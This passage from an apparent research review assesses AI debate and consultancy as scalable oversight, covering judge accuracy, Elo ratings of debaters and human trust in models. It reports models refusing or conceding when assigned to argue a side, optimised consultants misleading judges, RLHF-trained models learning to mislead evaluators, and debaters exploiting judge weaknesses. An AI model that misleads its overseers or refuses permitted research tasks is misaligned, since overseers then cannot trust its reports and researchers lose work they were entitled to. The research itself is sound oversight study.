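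Human judges responded to the debaters somewhat differently from AI judges. In a further trial with 519 judgments, people judged debates and consultancies by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 with four drafts (rated 79 by the AI judges) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts (rated −60). The debater in the main study was rated 141. People were less accurate with both weaker debaters than in any trial with GPT-4 models, which fits the general trend. But the two weaker debaters gave very similar results even though their ratings were 139 points apart, so a rating fitted to AI verdicts is only a rough guide to what will persuade a person.

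### Was it the model or the optimisation?

Both the underlying model and how hard the team had optimised its arguments varied in the tournament, so the result doesn't by itself show that scale helps.

The underlying model mattered more. Khan and colleagues found that it was the strongest indicator of persuasiveness, and the final ranking supports this. Sampling more drafts could lift a model past a somewhat stronger one. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts finished fourth, while GPT-4-Turbo with a single draft finished eleventh. But sampling could not make up for a large difference between models. All five versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo finished at the bottom, and even the one with 16 drafts lost to Claude 1.3 with a single draft.

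This supports the idea that more capable models make better debaters, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the chart's 20 points come from only four models, and 19 of them from three. GPT-4-Turbo also differed from GPT-3.5-Turbo in much more than size, including training and the ability to follow a complicated prompt.

Optimisation had a smaller effect, and any effect on human judges' accuracy is hard to see. The team's first human trial used a version of GPT-4 with no sampling or refinement, and the last used GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts. Accuracy in fixed debates stayed between 86% and 92% across the trials, but the questions, prompts and word limits also changed, which could have hidden a modest benefit. With AI judges, accuracy rose as Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo chose from more drafts.

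*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small replication by Fleming, also found a large gain without optimisation. Fleming ran the team's code with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and one draft per turn. The judge got 33 of 40 questions right (82.5%) after a debate and 16 of 40 without help. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from having two capable models debate using quotes from the story. With so few questions, the 82.5% has a standard error of about six points, so it doesn't show that unoptimised debaters are better than the original ones.

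In their first human trial, Khan and colleagues found an advantage for debate over consultancy with GPT-4, before they added any optimisation. A few months earlier, Michael and colleagues had found no advantage with GPT-4. Better prompting is a likely reason for the difference. GPT-4 had repeated many quotations in the earlier NYU debates, and the new prompts told debaters to bring fresh ones and to respond to their opponent. In a separate test, adding the private scratchpad considerably raised the ratings of both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, so a debater can become more effective without any change to the model.

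### Perhaps the models were just bad liars

Like GPT-4 in the NYU experiment, these debaters had been trained with rewards for honesty, so the wrong side may have lost because that training made its debater argue less forcefully for a false answer.

Models assigned the wrong answer often showed reluctance to defend it, conceding even when the prompt told them not to. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to improve an argument. Each concession gives the judge the right answer without the judge having to weigh the arguments. If the wrong side always conceded, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the method would be useless on questions where the debaters don't know the answer.

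To limit this, Khan and colleagues chose wrong answers with some support in the story and gave both sides identical prompts. They selected prompts by Elo rating because a prompt that makes liars confess raises judge accuracy but makes the debater win less often. They still listed honesty training as an important limitation and left open whether debate would work with deceptive models.

When a commenter raised the same objection online, Khan called it a major limitation (*All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies*). The team had tried a version of GPT-4 from before its helpfulness and honesty training, but it could barely follow the instructions. The natural alternative was a model trained for helpfulness but not honesty, and Khan said no leading lab was offering access to one. Fleming had hoped to run the test with an untuned Llama model but couldn't get it working in time.

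Honesty training could explain why judge accuracy rises with persuasiveness only if it handicapped the more persuasive debaters more when they argued the wrong side. If it lowered every debater's wrong-side Elo rating by the same amount, it would inflate the correct-side advantage equally for weak and strong debaters. Judge accuracy would then be too high everywhere, but it would still rise with persuasiveness. A larger handicap for the more persuasive debaters is possible, since the newer models may have had more thorough honesty training.

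An inability to lie doesn't easily explain the trend, at least the part that came from sampling. When the team optimised lone consultants in the same way, those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones, so sampling could evidently bring out some ability to mislead. In debate, where an opponent could answer back, the honest side improved more.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argued most persuasively for positions they already held, and presents this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But models can also sincerely believe something false. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the QuALITY questions correctly when it could read the story, so the right answer was nearly always the one it believed. We therefore can't tell from the tournament whether truth is easier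 to defend or whether models argue better for whatever they believe. If the second explanation is right, debate would favour any mistaken belief that the debaters share.

### Quotations and the judge's weaknesses

Judges' accuracy depended heavily on the verified quotations. When the team removed them and left only arguments, accuracy fell, because a liar could describe a story that didn't exist. When the team removed the arguments and left only quotations, accuracy was higher than with both. The arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one, at least with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. In a survey of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

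Khan and colleagues accepted that their result applies only where debaters can show the judge evidence it can trust. They suggested that debates in mathematics might need simulators and debates in physics could rely on experimental data. They also noted that some of a stronger model's knowledge may be hard to cite, and a quotation checker can't verify it.

Khan and colleagues also had to fix the AI judge. With its first instructions, it accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, favored longer arguments, and could change its verdict when the two answers swapped places. They rewrote the instructions, enforced strict word limits, and had the judge read every debate with the answers in both orders. Without the word limits, a debater could have gained Elo points by writing more, and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy might have looked quite different. The team knew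 about these weaknesses and could fix them, but a debater trained to win might exploit others before researchers find them.

### How hard did the debaters try to win?

Choosing among 16 drafts puts only mild pressure on a debater to exploit its judge. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a trick that reliably fools the judge. A debater with 16 drafts to choose from will have such a draft about once in 600 turns, so the trick will hardly affect the results. With reinforcement learning, however, the debater could learn to use the trick regularly once it appeared in training. This is how the debater in Anthropic's 2023 experiment picked up a stock phrase for defending wrong answers.

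Khan did not think the limitation was serious, arguing that best-of-N approximates reinforcement learning very well. That is reasonable for a small amount of training, which makes the model produce its more persuasive arguments more often. It is less convincing for a long training run, which can produce arguments that the original model would almost never have written. Even within the experiment, the benefit of sampling more drafts levelled off at 16 for GPT-4-Turbo, although the team also made the 32-draft version more random, which may have hurt it.

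Optimisation also worked best when it targeted the judge's own preferences. In the main tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both picked the drafts and judged the debates. When a different version of GPT-4 picked the drafts, judge accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with debater strength. Using the same model for both roles probably explains some of the effect, but it can't explain all of it, because the debaters still improved in front of judges that had played no part in picking drafts.

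In the forum discussion, Valentine expected that skilled people who knew they were debating before an AI judge would try odd adversarial strategies. He would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He didn't think this would count heavily against debate, because the language models of the time were far more vulnerable to such attacks than people are.

### How far the result reaches

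The title *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* is unqualified, and readers soon objected that the abstract was also too general. Valentine agreed to add caveats, and the abstract of the conference version specifies that the main finding is from the QuALITY dataset. He also noted that the team had tested the link between Elo and accuracy only on that dataset, and hoped that someone would test it on others.

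Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* described the debaters as trained to be persuasive, but the team had only prompted the models and selected among their outputs. The article also gave 54% as the AI judges' score without debate, when it was their score with a lone consultant. It includes a useful question from Geoffrey Irving, who asked in what way the debaters know more than the judge. Here they had read a story that the judge hadn't, but they may have been no better at reasoning.

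Anthropic's 2023 experiment found no strong trend on the same kind of task, perhaps because optimisation changed its debaters' ratings by only about 100 Elo points. Khan and colleagues compared debaters more than 260 points apart, which would make a trend much easier to see. Their debaters also had three rounds to answer each other instead of one.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) soon ran the wider test that Valentine had asked for. All their debaters did better when assigned the right answer. On tasks where the debaters quoted from a hidden text, stronger debaters again led to more accurate verdicts. Across all tasks, the improvement was marginal, and they called it a weakly positive sign for debate. Before their tournament, Khan and colleagues had also found that debate didn't help judges on questions where nothing was hidden, and they then settled on hidden stories.

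## Does the gain hold when the judge can see everything the debaters see?

The gain mostly does not hold, at least for models that researchers prompted to debate but did not train to win. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate usually raised their accuracy slightly or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. More persuasive debaters also no longer made a clear difference. Much of the evidence comes from one large 2024 study, whose models are now old.

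### How a hidden text can exaggerate debater strength

Suppose each story contains one passage that settles the question. A judge who sees the passage always answers correctly, and a judge who doesn't see it guesses. If the honest debater finds the passage with probability $s$, judge accuracy is

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}=\frac{1+s}{2}$$

A debater that finds the passage in 20% of stories brings the judge to 60% accuracy, and one that finds it in 60% of stories brings the judge to 80%. The judge gains 20 points from the stronger debater, although its arguments are no better.

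Now let the judge read the story as well and find the passage unaided with probability $r$. The judge has to guess only when both of them miss it. If they miss it independently of each other, accuracy is

$$1-\frac{(1-s)(1-r)}{2}$$

With $r=0.8$, the same improvement in the debater raises accuracy only from 92% to 96%. Giving the judge access to the story removes four fifths of the effect of debater strength.

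This invented example leaves out help with reasoning, which a real debater might give to a judge who has read the decisive passage but misunderstood it. To measure the effect of that help, researchers need tasks in which the judge already has all the material.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues ran the same protocols on nine tasks, three with a hidden text and six without:

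| Task | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Comprehension of long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the right answer |
| GPQA | The same science questions | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college questions in many subjects | Nothing |
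| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models into common falsehoods | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logical deductions from stated premises | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | Grade-school mathematics, with short programs as answers | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions about images | Nothing |

Every question had two possible answers, and the team sampled 128 questions per task. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides in three simultaneous rounds, submitting the best of four drafts each time. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. For comparison, each judge also answered the questions without a debate or the hidden text.

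Debate compared with direct answering as follows on the eight tasks without images:

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Open-information tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Only Pro 1.5 could read images, and on the image task debate made no significant difference to its accuracy (p = 0.11).

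Kenton and colleagues regard the two middle judges as the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Pro 1.5 was judging debaters as strong as itself, which is not the situation scalable oversight is meant for. That leaves one gain and one null result on the open-information tasks. The gain is not very secure, because with four judges a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.013.

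The results for Pro 1.5 best separate the effect of access to the text from the effect of ability, because the same model filled every role and the debaters had no skill that the judge lacked. They still helped on the hidden-text tasks, so the help must have come from what they had read. When the judge had the same material, debate made its judgments worse. In the story experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo also served as both debater and judge, and the judge gained 28 points.

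All four judges, including Gemma 7B, did best on the hidden-text tasks when they could read the article themselves. Debate therefore conveyed only part of the evidence in the article.

### Why a debate can make a good judge worse

Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy before the debate. Suppose the debate corrects a share $c$ of the judge's wrong answers and spoils a share $w$ of its right ones. Accuracy then changes by

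$$(1-a)\,c-a\,w$$

which is positive only if $c/w$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. A judge who is guessing gains as soon as corrections are likelier than spoiled answers. A judge who is already right 90% of the time gains only if a wrong answer is more than nine times as likely to change as a right one. Half of the text in a debate argues for the wrong answer, so this is a demanding condition.

On hidden-text tasks, judges start near $a=0.5$, where almost any useful argument helps, but they start far higher on many open-information tasks. Part of the difference in gain between the two kinds of task may therefore come from the judge's starting point rather than from the quality of the debaters' reasoning.

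Debate can improve accuracy even when the judge sees everything the debaters see. Carro and colleagues hid no text from their judges, and in the runs where they did not assign the AI judges a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy, 85.3%, and fell to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). When a judge starts at about 85%, debate raises its accuracy only if the judge is nearly six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

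Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also puts debate at a disadvantage. Developers tune models on questions and answers and select them on benchmarks in the same format, so models get much more practice at answering questions than at judging disputes about them. Showing the judges up to six example debates did not significantly improve their accuracy, and asking them to reason before giving a verdict tended to lower it or leave it unchanged. The team's explanation for the second result is that a weak judge following its own reasoning makes less use of the better reasoning in the transcript. On QuALITY, however, Khan and colleagues raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points with a few example debates, so practice at judging can help when the judge has to depend on the transcript.

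Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task in the 2024 study, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would be a significant lead over direct answering, or even a match with a judge who has read the article, and that they found neither.

### Persuasiveness with and without a hidden text

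These comparisons held the debater fixed. Kenton and colleagues also tested five different debaters. Four of them, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, wrote one draft each. The fifth was Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four drafts. The debaters wrote only opening arguments. The researchers sampled 512 pairings of different debaters, with an equal number from each dataset, and had Pro 1.5 judge them. They then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates and compared each debater's rating with the judge's accuracy.

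The rating formula uses 500 where the chess formula uses 400, so a 100-point lead means a 61% win rate instead of 64%. This study's ratings are therefore not directly comparable with those from Khan and colleagues' tournament.

On hidden-text tasks, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts, and the correct-side advantage seemed to grow slightly with rating. On open-information tasks, debaters differed less in rating and in the accuracy they produced, and the correct-side advantage showed no clear trend. Results were broadly similar with Pro 1.0 as the judge, except that Gemma 7B did relatively better.

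Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on the debaters when they can see the material. That would explain both halves of the result. A judge who can work out the answer will often give the same verdict whoever is arguing, which makes the differences in both ratings and accuracies smaller. An Elo rating on an open-information task therefore partly measures how much the judge relies on the debaters.

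Choosing the best of four drafts raised Pro 1.5's Elo rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. The formula for two equal debaters predicts this result when both sides become more convincing by about the same amount. Kenton and colleagues call it a mildly negative sign, since best-of-N is meant to stand in for training. The test is weak, though, because it used only four drafts.

The Elo study also had limited statistical power to detect a trend. Five debaters make ten pairs, so if the 512 debates were spread evenly, each pair met about 51 times across all the tasks. A win rate from 51 debates has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Because the debaters never replied to each other, the study also could not detect any advantage stronger models might have in refuting false arguments. Cutting the main debates from three turns to one made no significant difference,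 but those debates all used the same strong model.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which modelled its debates on the 2024 design, found a similar pattern on TruthfulQA. The debaters' score stayed flat as their general ability rose, while the judge's score rose with the judge's ability. The debaters' flat score was expected because they work against each other.

### Earlier tests without a hidden story

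Before settling on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten public benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. Debate was less accurate than a single model on all but TruthfulQA. That benchmark's questions are meant to draw out familiar falsehoods, so a second opinion may be unusually valuable there. The comparison favored the single model, because the team used its best score from four ways of prompting, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

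GPT-4 already scored above 70% on the first benchmarks the team tried, so they turned to a harder one, GPQA, to give the debaters more room to help. GPT-4 scored below 40% on it, even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The debates did not help there either. The debaters were copies of the judge, so they could not supply knowledge it lacked, and the team had the impression that they did not know enough to build a persuasive case.

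The team also tested debaters that were more capable than the judge, with GPT-4 arguing and Claude 2 judging. On MMLU and similar tasks, the judge did no better with the arguments than without them. Khan and colleagues guessed that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments, and recommended trying again with later models.

Debaters also conceded often on these benchmarks, because it can be hard to write a plausible proof of a false answer in mathematics or general knowledge. Concessions help the judge, so they can't explain why debate failed to help. But they make these benchmarks a poor test of how well a judge handles a debater who keeps defending a false answer.

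### Grade-school mathematics again

An independent replication tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only in mathematics, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It paired correct answers with 100 wrong answers and their false proofs. Seven models debated each other in a single-turn round robin before four judges. Debate beat consultancy only slightly and did not consistently beat direct answering. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

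The rankings suggest a reason. This is how each judge ranked the seven debaters by Elo rating, with 1 as the most persuasive:

| Debater | Llama 2 7B judge | Llama 3 8B judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo judge | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
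| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

On these problems, persuasiveness evidently did not follow mathematical ability. GPT-4o was one of the strongest models in the group, yet it never finished above fifth. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker at mathematics, finished first with two judges, one of which was GPT-4o. Two of the judges also ranked themselves or a closely related model first.

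The replication therefore shows that optimising for Elo would not have produced better verdicts here. It is much weaker evidence about whether more capable debaters would, because the more capable models did not have the highest Elo ratings. Capable models with thorough honesty training may have argued half-heartedly for false proofs and lost those debates badly, which would lower their average. In the story tournament, by contrast, the underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, so persuasiveness and ability rose together.

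### From missing quotations to missed arguments

The judges' mistakes also differ between the two kinds of task. When the judges couldn't see the story, they most often erred because an honest debater chose quotations poorly.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA, in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. In PrOntoQA, a question gives premises such as "Fae is a cat" and asks whether a conclusion about Fae follows. The right and wrong options are chains of reasoning that differ because the researchers negated some statements. The judge is given every premise and only needs to find the error in the false chain.

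| Main cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| Judge was inattentive | 0 | 2 |
| Honest debater argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
| Question was ambiguous | 0 | 6 |
| Verdict needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

In the PrOntoQA failures, the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly and the judge still chose the wrong answer, so better arguments would have added little. Only three of the 24 failures were due mainly to poor debating by the honest side. The sample is small and comes from two tasks and one AI judge, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The pattern fits the weak effect of debater strength, because a stronger debater helps only when the quality of the debating limits the judge's accuracy.

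The judges in these experiments had to weigh whole transcripts of free-form argument. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. In the original 2018 proposal, as Khan and colleagues point out, the judge had to rule on only one part of the dispute to settle the rest. A judge who checked a single disputed step in a PrOntoQA chain might make fewer mistakes than one who had to follow two complete arguments, but the failures above suggest that a weak judge can get even a clearly identified step wrong.

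Two-answer benchmarks always include a correct answer, so they don't show how a judge handles real problems where both models are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested this on programming problems, with two GPT-5 models each proposing a solution. Without a transcript, the judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time. That rose to 39% when the proposers argued separately as consultants and to 90% when they debated. In the rounds where both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were 62% accurate with consultants and 11% accurate with debate. The judge apparently treated the debate as a choice between the two solutions, even when it should have rejected both.

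### How much of the effect is access to evidence?

For prompted debaters, most of the measured effect of strength probably comes from access to evidence. The strongest support comes from experiments with one model in every role, where debate helped if the debaters had extra text and failed or did harm if they didn't. The ablation on QuALITY also supports this, since judges reached better verdicts with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that more rounds did not improve accuracy on QuALITY, which suggests that debaters gained nothing there by exposing flaws in each other's case. Elasky and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the earlier studies in which judges could read the passage.

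The five open-information text tasks had 640 questions in total. By a rough calculation that assumes judges were about 75% accurate and treats the two conditions as independent samples, the study would often have missed a difference of less than about five points. Better reasoning may therefore have raised the middle judges' accuracy by a few points without the study detecting it. By comparison, GPT-4-Turbo gained 28 points from debates about hidden stories. The two figures can't be subtracted from one another because they come from different judges and questions, and because they describe the whole benefit of debate, not the extra benefit from a stronger debater.

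Nobody has yet run the experiment that would properly divide the gain. It would use the same questions and the same range of debaters, once with the text hidden from the judge and once with it visible. Comparing the two versions of GPQA doesn't do this, because only the debaters' information changes. They receive an expert's explanation of the answer in the extractive version, and nobody receives one in the other.

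Access and ability are also less distinct than the task names suggest, because finding the decisive sentence in a long story takes skill. That skill would be useful wherever an AI has read far more than its overseer and can point to sources the overseer trusts.

On an open-information task, debaters may still know facts that the judge doesn't. A model answering a GPQA question, for example, may know some chemistry that its judge never learned. The non-expert human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were in this position, so some of their gain from debate probably came from facts the debaters supplied. Logic puzzles, programming and mathematics come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. On code and abstract puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of newer models, so better reasoning can help a judge that is able to use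 it.

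## Does help from a single model get better or worse as the model grows stronger?

Whether the help gets better or worse depends on whether the model argues for an answer or looks for faults in one. Judges became less accurate as models arguing alone became more persuasive, at least when those models argued for the wrong answer half the time. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the main evidence dates from 2022 and comes largely from one fairly easy task.

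### More persuasive consultants misled the judge

As Khan and colleagues optimised lone consultants to win more often, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, whereas in debate optimisation made it more accurate. Optimisation helped the consultants more when they defended wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that choosing among many drafts let the consultants explore deceptive approaches, and that they already argued well for right answers before optimisation.

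Some decline in the judge's accuracy was bound to happen. If a consultant defends each answer half the time and wins a share $w$ of the verdicts, with $w$ at least one half, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed $1.5-w$. The maximum is 90% when the consultant wins 60% of the time, and it falls to 60% when the consultant wins 90% of the time. Khan and colleagues included this limit in their trend line by adding a point for a consultant that always wins, so the line's slope is partly a result of arithmetic. Debate has no such limit, because every verdict against one debater is a win for the other.

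Taking the majority of several verdicts from the judge lowered accuracy by up to half a point in consultancy, though it raised accuracy by four points in debate. Stronger judge models also benefited hardly any more from consultancy than weaker ones did.

### Was assigned consultancy too easy to beat?

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected that debate researchers were comparing their method with an unnecessarily weak alternative, assigned consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A capable model free to choose its answer would usually pick the right one. He argued that assigned consultancy is like a one-round debate with one side removed at random.

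The judge may also have believed the consultant too readily. Suppose a judge scores arguments from 0 to 10 and accepts any answer whose argument scores above 5. If arguments for wrong answers score 6 and arguments for right ones score 8, the judge accepts everything and is right half the time. A threshold of 7 would make it right every time. But if optimisation then adds 1.5 points to every argument, the judge will accept everything again unless it raises the threshold further. So accuracy can fall even when right and wrong arguments remain just as easy to tell apart.

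Khan and colleagues found some evidence of this credulity. When they extended consultancies to up to six rounds, accuracy rose because consultants on the wrong side became less persuasive. They suggest that a judge who keeps asking questions may become less inclined to agree with the consultant.

Roger also pointed out that judge accuracy can fall even as the advantage of arguing for the truth grows. In an invented example, a consultant wins 80% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 40% when arguing for the wrong one. After optimisation, it wins 95% and 60% of the time. Judge accuracy falls from 70% to 67.5%, but the odds of winning with the right answer rise from 6 times the odds of winning with the wrong one to nearly 13 times. A consultant trained to win, and free to choose its side, would then have more reason to choose the right answer.

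In Roger's version of open consultancy, developers would train a model to pick an answer and defend it as convincingly as possible, then use the answer it picks. Suppose arguments for right answers convince the judge 55% of the time and arguments for wrong ones 50%, and the model can predict only these averages, not the judge's reaction to a particular argument. An assigned consultant would bring the judge to only 52.5% accuracy, but a model free to choose would do best by picking the right answer every time. Roger estimated a 70% chance that a trained version would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

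By the same reasoning, if wrong answers win 55% of the time and right ones 50%, the model does best by always choosing the wrong answer. Akbir Khan raised this worry in reply to Roger's post. Judges who aren't experts may find a false argument as convincing as a true one, and a model could write plausible proofs both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who saw each proof separately might accept both, but in a debate the judge has to choose between them.

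Another commenter on the post also defended the 50/50 split, worrying that judges would stop paying attention once a model became fairly trustworthy. Overseers might then have to focus on the cases where the model errs, which would bring the odds of a right answer back towards even.

### When the consultant chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler form of open consultancy that involved no training. They reused their assigned consultancies, keeping only those in which Gemini Pro 1.5 defended the answer it would have given if asked directly. That answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the open-information text questions and 71% of the image questions.

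Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. They were also less accurate when the consultant chose a wrong answer than when it was assigned one, perhaps because the questions a strong model gets wrong tend to be harder.

Let $c$ be the share of questions the consultant gets right, and suppose the judge accepts a share $b$ of its answers, right or wrong. The judge's accuracy is

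$$cb+(1-c)(1-b)$$

If the judge accepts 95% of the consultant's answers, its accuracy is 81% when the consultant is right 84% of the time and 90% when the consultant is right 94% of the time. As with a judge that accepts every proposal, accuracy rises even though the judge is no better at spotting errors. It would be more accurate still if it accepted every answer without reading the arguments.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other opposes it. Compared with open consultancy, judges did somewhat worse when the first debater's choice was right, but much better when it was wrong. On hidden-text tasks, open consultancy still gave higher accuracy overall because right choices were so common. Adding an opponent to a model that is usually right is risky for the same reason that debate is risky for an already accurate judge.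 If the model is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy improves only if judges gain more than 19 points on its wrong answers for each point they lose on its right ones.

Roger wrote in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post that he wasn't surprised. He sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and it can't catch the model's own mistakes. He was more interested in whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would learn to argue for answers it believes are wrong, which an experiment without training can't test.

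### People who check the answer and still believe it

Human judges also tend to defer to a capable model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On MMLU, a set of school and college questions, longer conversations went with worse results. People exchanged an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they didn't consult the model at all. This pattern fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and trusting the model when you don't, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

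That strategy works well with a mediocre model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 60% right, both overall and on the questions the person can't answer. Together they score 72%, which is 12 points better than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the pair scores 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 points. In both cases, the person catches no errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

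Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions in law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They could consult GPT-3.5, which scored 75% alone. People who talked to it freely scored 69%, significantly less than the model. Those who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. They read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online, and half also got GPT-4's suggestions about what to research. The suggestions did not help overall. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues stress that this result covers only simple protocols, and they did not test debates with several rounds. The result does show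 that access to outside evidence may not be enough if the judge starts out trusting the model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training on human feedback made models more convincing but no better at the task, and that evaluators then made more errors. Unlike an assigned consultant, these models were not told to defend a wrong answer.

### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

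The largest studies of AI persuasion suggest that it depends on what made the model persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They measured how far people's opinions moved and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Some changes to the models affected the two measures very differently:

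| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, with the same later training | +1.8 | Higher |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
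| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Greater scale alone thus made models both more persuasive and more accurate. Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies made them more persuasive but less accurate. This is a form of best-of-N sampling, which also made consultants more misleading in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, persuasiveness did not reliably rise with scale.

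Models persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and their accuracy tended to fall when they were pushed to give more. With a prompt that asked for facts and evidence, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, and once the team accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones gave no extra advantage.

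A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The study also tested whether people notice inaccurate claims. The share of these claims varied widely between models but had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and were just as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot.

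The AI had an advantage when it made many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the team limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Khan and colleagues set a word limit, and their consultants might have misled the judge more without it.

Both studies measured changes of opinion on questions with no answer key, so they can't measure judge accuracy. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team contacted people again five to ten months later. But a judge gives a verdict right after reading the argument, when the effect is strongest.

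### Larger critics and subtler flaws

A critique can be easier to check than an argument for a whole answer, because it points to one supposed error. For example, to confirm that a summary leaves out a character's death, a judge needs to find only one passage in the story.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models of five sizes to write critiques. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a model described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story takes place in a video game. The same model learned to write answers, judge whether an answer had flaws, describe the flaws and revise the answer, so the critic had no knowledge that the answering model lacked.

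Critiques by the best model helped people find flaws in summaries. People found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries without help and in 78% when they were shown eight suggested critiques. Some of the extra flaws were minor, so the team also asked writers to hide a deliberate flaw in a summary. People found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The help didn't make people much more gullible either, because the summary's writer considered 71% of the critiques people wrote with help valid, compared with 73% without.

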